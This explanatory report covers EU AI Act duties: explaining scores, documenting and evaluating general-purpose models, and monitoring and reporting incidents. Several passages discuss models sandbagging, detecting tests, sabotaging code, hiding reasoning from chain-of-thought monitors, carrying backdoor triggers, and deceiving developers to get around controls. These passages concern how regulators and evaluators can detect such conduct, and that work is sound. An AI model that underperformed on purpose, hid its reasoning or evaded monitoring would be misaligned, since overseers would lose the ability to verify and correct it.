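> We have refused your loan application. Our scoring system recommended the refusal, and a loan officer checked your payment record and followed the recommendation. The system used three facts about you: your income of €30,000 a year, two missed payments and one year at your current address. The missed payments counted most. If you had missed none and everything else had been the same, we would have approved the loan, but we would still have refused it if you had missed one. You can tell us if any of these facts is wrong, give us your point of view and ask us to review the decision.

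The officer's text helps the officer decide whether to override the score, so it includes points and a warning. The applicant has no use for points. Her letter explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires, and uses the kind of counterfactual that the Court of Justice found acceptable. If a payment she made was recorded as missed, she can use the letter to dispute the record. Neither text contains the formula, although the bank could disclose it here without confusing many people.

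This split is exact, but it depends on which reference applicant the supplier chooses. If the supplier compares the applicant with someone who earns €60,000, has missed no payments and has also lived at their address for one year, the gap is 75 points. Income now accounts for 15 of them, missed payments for 60 and time at the address for none. Both splits are correct, so the supplier has to state which reference it used. The counterfactuals don't use a reference, so they stay the same.

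### Why the split breaks down in a neural network

The formula subtracts 30 points for a missed payment, whoever the applicant is. A neural network combines its inputs through many layers, so the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

Suppose the supplier replaces the formula with a network that has learned to subtract 60 points when an applicant has missed payments and has lived at their address for less than two years, but nothing when only one of these is true. The refused applicant meets both conditions and the reference applicant meets neither, so their scores differ by 60 points. How much of that difference is due to the missed payments?

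One method starts with the refused applicant and removes one factor at a time. Removing the missed payments raises the score by 60 points, and so does a longer stay at the address. Each factor therefore gets −60, which adds up to twice the gap. A second method starts with the reference applicant and adds one factor at a time. Neither factor lowers the score alone, so each gets 0. A third method averages over the two orders in which the factors could be added. The factor added second gets the full −60, and each is second in one of the two orders, so each gets −30 on average.

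None of these methods is wrong. When factors interact, there is no single correct answer to how much each one contributed, even with full access to the network's parameters. Two providers can therefore choose different methods and both defend their choices.

The third method is the idea behind SHAP, a popular attribution tool. Thirty factors have more than a billion combinations, so the software often has to estimate the average. LIME, another popular tool, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. Because the copies vary at random, LIME can give different and even contradictory explanations of the same output, as Schnurr notes. He adds that developers can manipulate such explanations. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn of "fairwashing", in which an explanation tool makes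 a biased model look fair.

Identifying the factors behind a score is harder when the input is text. The credit network has a few inputs with obvious meanings, but the CV screener receives thousands of tokens. An analyst has to decide whether a factor is a word, a sentence or a whole job, and deleting any of them may produce a CV unlike anything the model has seen before. Asking the model to explain its score avoids these choices, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model produced the score.

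A wrong attribution can do more harm than no attribution. Research that Schnurr reviews found that people adapt their decisions to the explanations they see, even in later cases that the explanations did not cover. They also followed explanations more readily when these confirmed what they already believed. A loan officer who distrusts applicants who move often might take an unreliable attribution as proof that the distrust is justified, which is nearly the opposite of what Article 14 is meant to achieve.

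### What deployers can use instead

A provider that cannot reliably explain individual outputs can still tell deployers a lot about how the system behaves. Schnurr suggests building on model cards, which are short standard summaries of a model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. For a high-risk system, the card would also have to cover the software around the model. For example, if the screener cuts off every CV after three pages, the recruiter needs to know that, but a description of the language model alone would not include it.

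Measured accuracy is the most important entry, but it is hard to establish. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. Accuracy is even harder to establish in hiring because, as Schnurr observes, it is not clear by whose standards a candidate was a good choice. The software company could report how often the screener agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters. That is useful as long as the manual describes the figure as agreement and doesn't present it as the share of candidates who turned out well. Schnurr also proposes, as a general minimum, that a system should be at least as accurate as the average human at the same task, or as a better non-AI system already in common use.

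The screener's overall rate of disagreement with the panel can hide a much higher rate for some kinds of CV. If it disagrees on 10 percent of all CVs but on 35 percent of those with a career break, recruiters need the second figure to know which results to check again. Such known failure conditions belong in the instructions under Article 13, and a provider can describe them without explaining the model's mechanism.

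Schnurr thinks that in some cases, stating how unsure a system is may reduce risk more effectively than giving an explanation. Suppose the software company runs the screener ten times on one CV and gets scores between 35 and 62. If the cut-off is 60, the recruiter should read that CV, because the scores fall on both sides of it. A narrow range would not guarantee that the scores are right, because a model can make the same mistake ten times.

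Counterfactual tests remain valid for a neural network because they rerun the system that made the decision rather than a simplified copy. In the network example, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have passed without the missed payments, and also after two years at her address, even though 60 and 60 make no sense as shares of the gap. But a provider can choose which counterfactuals to show, and some describe changes that nobody can make. A test that changes only an applicant's recorded sex will also miss a model that infers sex from the rest of the CV.

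The remaining option is to use a simpler model. Some researchers want providers to abandon opaque models for high-stakes decisions, while others think that better predictions can be worth more than explanations. Schnurr expects simple models to be less accurate in general, but he notes that specialised ones can do fairly well on tables of data. A bank should at least test a simple model before it buys a neural network, because the loss in accuracy might be small. The loss is likely to be larger for CVs and other free text. Simple models can also be hard to use. One study in Schnurr's review found that some supposedly interpretable models were worse than opaque ones at helping people anticipate the output.

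### What remains unclear

Schnurr found no agreed way to measure interpretability, and therefore no threshold for how much is sufficient. The Act also doesn't specify how detailed the instructions must be, or when a provider must use a simpler model or an attribution method. He doubts that one rule could work for both medical devices and hiring tools, and recommends separate guidance for each field.

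*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight experts in law, compliance and AI, held between December 2024 and March 2025. The experts said that explainability has no agreed definition and that the Act does not specify what counts as interpretable. One called tools like SHAP too technical for most users, and several feared that companies would produce superficial explanations only to comply formally. Only eight of the fifty people contacted took part, so the study can't show how common these views are, but the complaints match the gaps Schnurr found in the text.

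Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill such gaps. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, but they were not ready in July 2026. If no suitable standard is available, Article 41 allows the Commission to set common specifications itself.

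The Commission's guidelines are not much further along. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published a draft on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. That was more than three months after the due date given in IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, cover only which systems are high-risk, and leave the requirements themselves to later guidelines. Businesses could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The European Commission has adopted its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, but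 these cover the chatbot notices and content labels of Article 50, not the interpretability of a score under Article 13.

Without an official threshold, a provider has to set its own and be ready to defend it. The software company could give recruiters 200 scored CVs, including 50 whose scores a panel considers clearly wrong, and count how many of the 50 they catch with and without the instructions. If they catch 22 without the instructions and 40 with them, the company has evidence for its assessment under point 2(e) of Annex IV. If the number hardly changes, the company needs to rewrite the instructions, even if they are complete.

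## Documenting a general-purpose model and opening it to evaluators

The software company in the screening example depends on the developer of its language model for most facts about the model. The AI Act requires that developer to document the model for the authorities and for companies like this one. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also evaluate it and answer to outsiders who check the results.

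### Articles 53 and 55

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must supply separate documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

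Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documents for the authorities, and Annex XII does the same for the documents for other companies. The documents for the authorities start with a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, the systems it can be built into, the acceptable use policies, the release date, and the architecture and number of parameters (Prighter's *Annex XI*). The documents for other companies start with much the same description (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*).

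Under Article 53, the second set must also give the companies that receive it a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Suppose the software company wants to warn recruiters that the screener underrates CVs translated from Polish. It may need to know how well the model handles Polish, and it can argue that Article 53 requires the developer to tell it. The developer can object that some details are trade secrets, which Article 53 also protects.

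A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on usage does not have to prepare either set of documents. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents (activeMind.legal's *Article 55*), and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attacks.

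The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for frontier models. The European Commission is reviewing this figure, according to its *General-Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the Code of Practice assumed that these rules would cover only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

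Neither article mentions activations or chains of thought. Those appear only in the Code.

### Two ways to show compliance

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

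*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states at the start of its safety chapter that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find that a provider breached Article 55 despite taking every step in the Code. Following a harmonised standard would give the provider more protection, because it creates a presumption of compliance.

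A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Articles 53 and 55 both contain this rule, and Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the Article 55 version. The provider can choose its own methods, but it has no agreed list to point to when persuading the Commission that they are adequate.

Twenty-one companies were on the Commission's list of full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta was not on the list. The Commission notes that new signatures may take time to appear.

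### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter provides a Model Documentation Form, on which a provider can record the information about its model that Article 53 requires. A reader can easily see whether something is missing from the form, but needs other evidence to confirm what the provider has entered, such as the date on which the training data ends.

### The Model Report

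The main document for a model with systemic risk is the Safety and Security Model Report. Each signatory to the Code gives this report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.7 set out what the report contains and when the signatory must update it.

The report first describes the model, its development and its expected use (Measure 7.1). The provider must disclose the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The provider must also describe the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse to help with. An evaluator can compare the model's behaviour with these statements.

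Measure 7.2 requires providers to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable. They have to define acceptability in advance, mostly by setting measurable tiers of capability for each risk. Suppose a provider sets the dangerous tier for cyber attacks at completing more than 20 percent of a set of simulated attacks, and its new model completes 8 percent. Besides reporting this result, the provider must explain why the safety margin is wide enough, given that better prompting might have raised the score, the model's abilities might improve after the test, and users might get around the safeguards.

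The provider must then name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. For this model, one might be access to a new tool that raises the success rate. If the justification relies on a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, it would also fail if the chain of thought stopped revealing what the monitor looks for. These conditions are valuable to a regulator because they commit the provider, before release, to what would prove it wrong. A vague condition such as "a significant change in the risk environment" would lose that value.

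Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and to explain how the provider ran and scored each evaluation. The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability. It must also describe the safeguards' limitations. Samwald and colleagues mention, for example, that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot.

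For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These let the AI Office see what the test looked like and whether the scoring made sense, but five are too few to reliably reveal rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 10 percent of its runs, the chance that five random samples contain no cheating is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. If it cheats in 1 percent, the chance is about 95 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, the AI Office would need 29 samples at the higher rate and 299 at the lower one. The Code lets the AI Office ask for a "sufficiently large number", so it should work out how many it needs before asking.

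The provider must add any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it wasn't randomly selected. The measure doesn't specify whether a sample has to include the chain of thought. Without the chain of thought, the AI Office may be unable to tell whether a model solved a task as intended or exploited a loophole in the test.

Measure 7.4 adds the reports of outside evaluators, if available. If the provider used no outside evaluators, it must justify that. Measure 7.5 requires information about developments that materially change the risks, such as a new training technique.

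Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report when something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. Measure 7.7 allows a provider acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the provider must immediately send an interim version with the justification and the material changes.

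The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security laws require. Under Measure 10.2, the provider publishes a summary for the public only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The software company that depends on the model might therefore never see the full report.

### Where the Code names internal signals

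The safety chapter mentions internal signals in seven places. In the table, "duty" means something signatories have committed to do, since the Code binds only them.

| Place | Signal | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.4 | Activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought | Access for evaluation teams, "as appropriate" | Duty, with a condition |
| Measure 3.5, evaluator access | Chains of thought | Access for outside evaluators after release, "if available" | Duty, with exceptions |
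| Measure 3.5, monitoring methods | Hidden chains of thought | Monitoring what third parties cannot see | Example |
| Measure 5.1, point 1 | Chains of thought | Filtering training data that could make them unfaithful | Example |
| Measure 5.1, point 8 | Chains of thought | New techniques for making the reasoning transparent | Example |
| Measure 7.5 | Chains of thought | Reporting that they have become less legible to humans | Example of how to meet a duty |
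| Glossary, "internal validity" | Reasoning traces | Using them to show that a test result is sound | Example within a definition |

Only Appendix 3.4 goes beyond written reasoning. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Gradients measure how much a result would change if the model's parameters or input changed slightly. They help researchers find which parts of a model or an input matter for a given output.

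The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This makes it hard to read "as appropriate" as letting the provider decide whether to give access to any of this, because access depends on what the evaluation needs. For example, a team needs activations to check whether a probe for deception works, but not to count how many chemistry questions a model answers correctly. The provider must consider the security risks of such deep access, but the appendix requires appropriate security measures for the evaluation to address them.

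Measure 7.5 is harder to apply. It requires providers to report material changes in the risk landscape, and a less legible chain of thought is one example of information that helps to assess whether safeguards still work. A provider whose safeguards include a chain-of-thought monitor would almost certainly have to report such a change, but one that never relied on the chain of thought might argue that the change is immaterial. The drop in monitorability that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra seems to belong in this part of a Model Report if any of the model's safeguards depend on reading its reasoning.

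Measure 5.1 treats unfaithful chains of thought as an undesirable tendency, but it lists filtering training data only as one possible safeguard. It does not require a model to produce a chain of thought, faithful or not. A signatory could ignore both examples in the measure and comply by using other safeguards, as long as these are appropriate and withstand deliberate attempts to break them.

The Code also lists a lack of explainability or transparency among the possible sources of systemic risk, but it doesn't specify a signal that would remedy this. It never mentions probes, circuits or a model's reports about itself. A provider can still use them, but it has to justify that choice itself.

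### The standard of rigour

Signatories must conduct their main evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Regulators can use this standard to judge evidence from inside a model as well as ordinary test results.

An evaluation has internal validity if its result is as accurate as possible for the test setting and free from methodological errors. Suppose a provider gives its model 300 simulated programming tasks in which it has the opportunity to sabotage a colleague's code, and it never does. An evaluator should first check whether 300 runs are enough. A model that sabotages 1 percent of tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of sabotaging none of the 300, and if customers gave it 100,000 tasks, it would sabotage about 1,000 of them. The evaluator should also check whether the model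 was able to sabotage the code and whether the tasks had appeared in its training data.

The glossary lists several ways to show internal validity, including large enough samples, statistical tests, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of what the model did. It also lists reasoning traces, provided they represent the model's "inner workings" and evaluators can read them. A provider that wants to use the chain of thought to prove that the model did not intend to sabotage the code therefore first needs other evidence that the chain of thought is faithful.

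External validity is how well the result predicts the model's behaviour outside the test. The provider can support it by documenting how the test differs from real use and how varied the test conditions were. If the simulated code consists of ten-line files with no edit history, the model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The 300 clean runs would then be accurate but provide little evidence of how the model would behave when working for a bank.

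An evaluation is reproducible if others get consistent results using the same data, methods, code and conditions. The provider can show this by having an independent group repeat the evaluation or by giving the AI Office the data and code. In practice, the provider also has to keep the model version it tested, because a later version may behave differently.

The provider must also get the best performance it can out of the model during these tests, known in the Code as elicitation, because a weak result proves very little if the evaluators made little effort. Evaluators should at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and test it with tools like those it will have after release. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

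The standard applies to internal signals through Appendix 3.3, which requires evaluations to assess how well the safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them. If a provider counts a deception probe among its safeguards, it must therefore test the probe. For internal validity, it should check that the probe responds to deception and not to something that often accompanies it, such as a particular topic. For external validity, it needs to test the probe on cases unlike those in its training data. For reproducibility, another team with the same model and data should get the same detection and false-alarm rates.

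Reproducibility is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the Code's definition keeps the method fixed. Mahale's explanations from circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the analyst's settings, but rerunning one analysis with the same settings may well produce the same explanation. That explanation would count as reproducible even though it depends on an arbitrary choice, and a regulator who asks only whether a second team reproduced it will miss the weakness. This is a problem of internal validity, which the glossary suggests checking by varying individual parts of an evaluation to see whether the result holds.

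The Code doesn't set thresholds, such as a minimum number of runs or a maximum false-alarm rate. Providers have to justify their own, as they do for the interpretability of a high-risk system. The lighter tests that providers run periodically between full assessments don't have to meet the standard.

### Who can check the provider's claims

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the provider's own teams, to test the model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in evaluating models and adequate information security. To be independent, they must not depend on the provider financially or operationally, and the provider must not control their conclusions.

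A provider can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A regulator should look closely at how the provider advertised the call, because poor terms could explain why no one came forward.

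Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of access and resources as the provider's internal teams. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also get enough computing power for long and repeated runs, relevant information about the training data, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs without permission, which makes it harder for the provider to train the model to pass their tests.

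Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents required by Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A misleading answer can lead to a middle-tier fine, while companies that mislead authorities about a high-risk system face only the lowest tier. A developer that tells the Commission that its chain-of-thought monitor catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts therefore needs test results to support the figure.

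The AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92* if documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. The article mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code.

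*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what those means can be. The European Commission may ask for the model's parameters, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The wording on the system's state very likely covers activations, since they are part of a running model's state, although the regulation does not mention them. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify what it wants and by when.

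The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

The AI Office has started with milder measures. In August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking about their security and copyright practices (GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* points out that a request does not mean the AI Office has found a breach. The European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

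Some developers have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for these embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and unilaterally committed Anthropic to them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026).

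An embedded evaluator could in principle examine a model during training and see how the company's staff use it. But the pledges are voluntary, and working inside a company makes independence harder to protect. If the company pays the evaluators' salaries or can veto their findings, they would not count as independent under the Code, however much access they have.

### What queries alone cannot verify

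Many outsiders can only send prompts to the model and read its answers, as any customer can. This is enough to test claims about how the output changes with the input, such as the one the engineer tested by deleting the gap from the applicant's CV and rerunning the screener. But several claims that a Model Report is likely to contain can't be tested this way.

To test a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluator asks for help with a cyber attack and gets a refusal, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. In either case, the model may still know how to carry out the attack.

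Evaluators also can't establish which model is answering their queries. A provider could evaluate one version and serve another, or change the system prompt after the evaluation. Differences in the answers might raise suspicion, but a single model's answers also vary by chance. Someone with access to the hosting infrastructure can compare the parameters in use with those of the evaluated version.

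A customer can't check claims about a model's activations unless the provider publishes the parameters. An evaluator has to run a probe to measure its detection rate, and alter a circuit to test it. The provider may also hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, and an evaluator can't tell from a summary what it leaves out.

Evaluators also need information about the training data, because a high score on a safety test may mean either that the model behaves well or that the test questions and their ideal answers were in that data. Unusual fluency on one test can suggest the latter, but it is not enough to confirm it.

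Finally, queries can't rule out behaviour that occurs only in response to a rare trigger. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the model inserts faulty code whenever its input contains a particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 such sequences, far too many to try. An evaluator with access to the parameters can search for the trigger in other ways, but may still not find it.

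A provider that knows who is querying its model could give the evaluator's account special treatment, so even an ordinary query test can mislead. The implementing regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission have the provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's access.

The Commission now has the legal power to request nearly all the access these checks require, but it may not have enough staff to use that power. When the Code came out, the experts who led work on its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain later found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

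## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

Tests before release can miss rare faults, and a system can get worse once customers start using it. The AI Act therefore requires companies to keep records of a high-risk system in use, check those records for faults and report the serious ones. Signatories of the Code of Practice have made similar commitments for models with systemic risk.

### Logs

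Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Providers of other systems have to work out which events to record.

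A useful log entry for the CV screener would contain the time, an identifier for the CV, the score, what the recruiter did with it, and the versions of the language model and the scoring instructions. The versions are easy to forget, but if the software company rewrites the instructions without logging the change, nobody can later rerun the applicant's CV under the conditions that produced her score of 41. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists audit trails too poor for forensic review as one of the governance failures of AI agents.

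Article 12 doesn't mention the chain of thought. The software company could log it, and its engineer might find the log useful when a score looks wrong. But a chain of thought often repeats what the model has read, so the log might reveal the illness that explains an applicant's gap in employment.

Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the screener as the instructions describe and to pass relevant findings to the software company. If the employer has reason to think the screener poses a risk, it must stop using it and inform the company and the authorities. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must tell the company immediately, and then the authorities.

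The employer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that the provider controls. But under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. An applicant rejected in January might complain in August, when the employer may already have deleted the record.

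The employer could base its retention period on the national time limit for discrimination claims and record that reason. It could also log an identifier instead of the CV, so that fewer people can connect a score with a name. The log entry and the CV then need the same deletion date, because the identifier is useless for a rerun once the CV is gone.

### The provider's monitoring plan

*Article 72*, the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, requires the software company to collect and analyse data on the screener's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the company to check whether the screener still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the company must also analyse how the screener interacts with other AI systems, which might include the chatbots that applicants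 use to write their CVs.

The monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation under Annex IV. The original Act required the Commission to adopt an implementing act with a template for this plan by 2 February 2026. Since the July 2026 amendment, the Commission must instead issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Unlike an implementing act, the guidance will not bind providers. Older pages still give the February 2026 date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* prints the old sentence directly after the new one.

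The new date is three months before the rules for Annex III systems start. That is too late to begin planning, but a provider can draft a plan from the article itself. The plan should name a data source, a threshold and a response for each way the system could fail. The table shows this for the screener, with invented figures.

| Possible failure | Data | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores become less accurate | Recruiters on a panel rate 200 random CVs a month | Disagreement rises from 10 to 15 percent | Engineers look for the cause within a week |
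| The screener disadvantages one group | Pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, rerun after every change | Typical scores differ by more than 3 points | The company withdraws the change |
| Recruiters trust the score too much | Share of scores that recruiters overrule, from employers' logs | Share falls below 1 percent | The company revises its instructions |
| Something nobody foresaw | Complaints and reports from employers | Any report of unlawful treatment | A lawyer and an engineer assess it the same day |

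A threshold is useful only if the sample is large enough. If the panel's true rate of disagreement is still 10 percent, a sample of 200 CVs will reach 15 percent by chance in only about 2 percent of months. A sample of 20 would reach it in about a third of months, and after so many false alarms the engineers would soon stop investigating.

Employers hold much of this data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the software company's contract should give it access to the logs, with names removed. Police forces and other law enforcement bodies don't have to hand over sensitive operational data. Financial institutions and makers of some regulated products that already have a monitoring plan under other EU law can add the missing elements to that plan, if the result gives equivalent protection.

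### Serious incidents in high-risk systems

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred. The provider must do so as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days, and this period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, even if the provider has not yet heard of it. If the deployer waits ten days to tell the provider, the provider may have only five days left to report.

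The limit is ten days if someone has died. It is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of the law that harms people in several member states. A provider has 15 days to report that one employer's screener unlawfully marks down older applicants, but may have only two if the same fault affects applicants across Europe.

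A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who finds a faulty scoring instruction should therefore save the old version and its logs, and have the company notify the authority, before fixing it. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

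One odd score is not a serious incident. For a screener, the relevant harm is usually a breach of law that protects fundamental rights, which may show up only when someone compares thousands of scores. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of the reporting duty. A provider that never looks for patterns will have little to report, so an authority should be somewhat suspicious of an empty incident file.

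### Models with systemic risk

Signatories of the Code also commit to monitoring their models after release. Under Measure 3.5, they must use this monitoring to determine whether a systemic risk might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories that build their own products on the model must also monitor it in those products.

The measure lists eleven example methods. Signatories must take them into account but need not use them all. Four invite people to report problems: user feedback, reporting channels that may be anonymous, incident forms, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find faults. Another four rely on outside groups or data: community-run tests and leaderboards, regular talks with affected groups, support for independent research, and searches of software repositories, known malware and social media for signs of how people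 use the model. Signatories can also collect information about breaches of their usage rules and log inputs and outputs with techniques that protect privacy.

The eleventh method is to monitor aspects of the model that outsiders can't see. The measure's example is hidden chains of thought in models whose parameters are not public. Often only the provider can examine these.

Measure 3.5 partly addresses this by giving outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its chains of thought "if available". They also get the version with the fewest safeguards and its chains of thought. A provider that offers only summaries of existing chains of thought would probably fall short, since the text doesn't mention summaries. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models applies here too.

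The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential data, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. But these evaluators have access to the model, not to customers' sessions, so they can see how the model reasons about their own prompts but can't check whether the provider's monitor catches misuse by real customers.

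Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The table compares its deadlines for a first report with those of Article 73.

| Harm | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
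| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's reporting periods start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after it hears of the harm. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

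The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and the signatory's response and recommendations. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks. It then sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. This report must include a root-cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind those outputs, and any safeguard that failed. The final report must also mention related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

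Samwald and colleagues warn that companies can't wait until they learn of an incident to gather this information, because they may have lost or overwritten it by then. Signatories must keep what they collect for at least five years. Privacy law can limit this period, as it can the six months under Article 26, because the retention period is "without prejudice" to other EU law. Signatories also redact reports as far as that law requires.

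The Commission has published a template for reporting these incidents and stresses that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover these incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises companies subject to both reporting duties to align their processes where possible.

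### Incident duties in US states

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Developers should check the text of the Illinois law for its deadline.

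California's definition is much narrower than the Code's. It covers theft of a model's parameters, or loss of control over a model, only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category doesn't require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might discover such deception by reading a chain of thought, so an internal signal could start the 15-day reporting period.

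### Ten serious sessions among ten million

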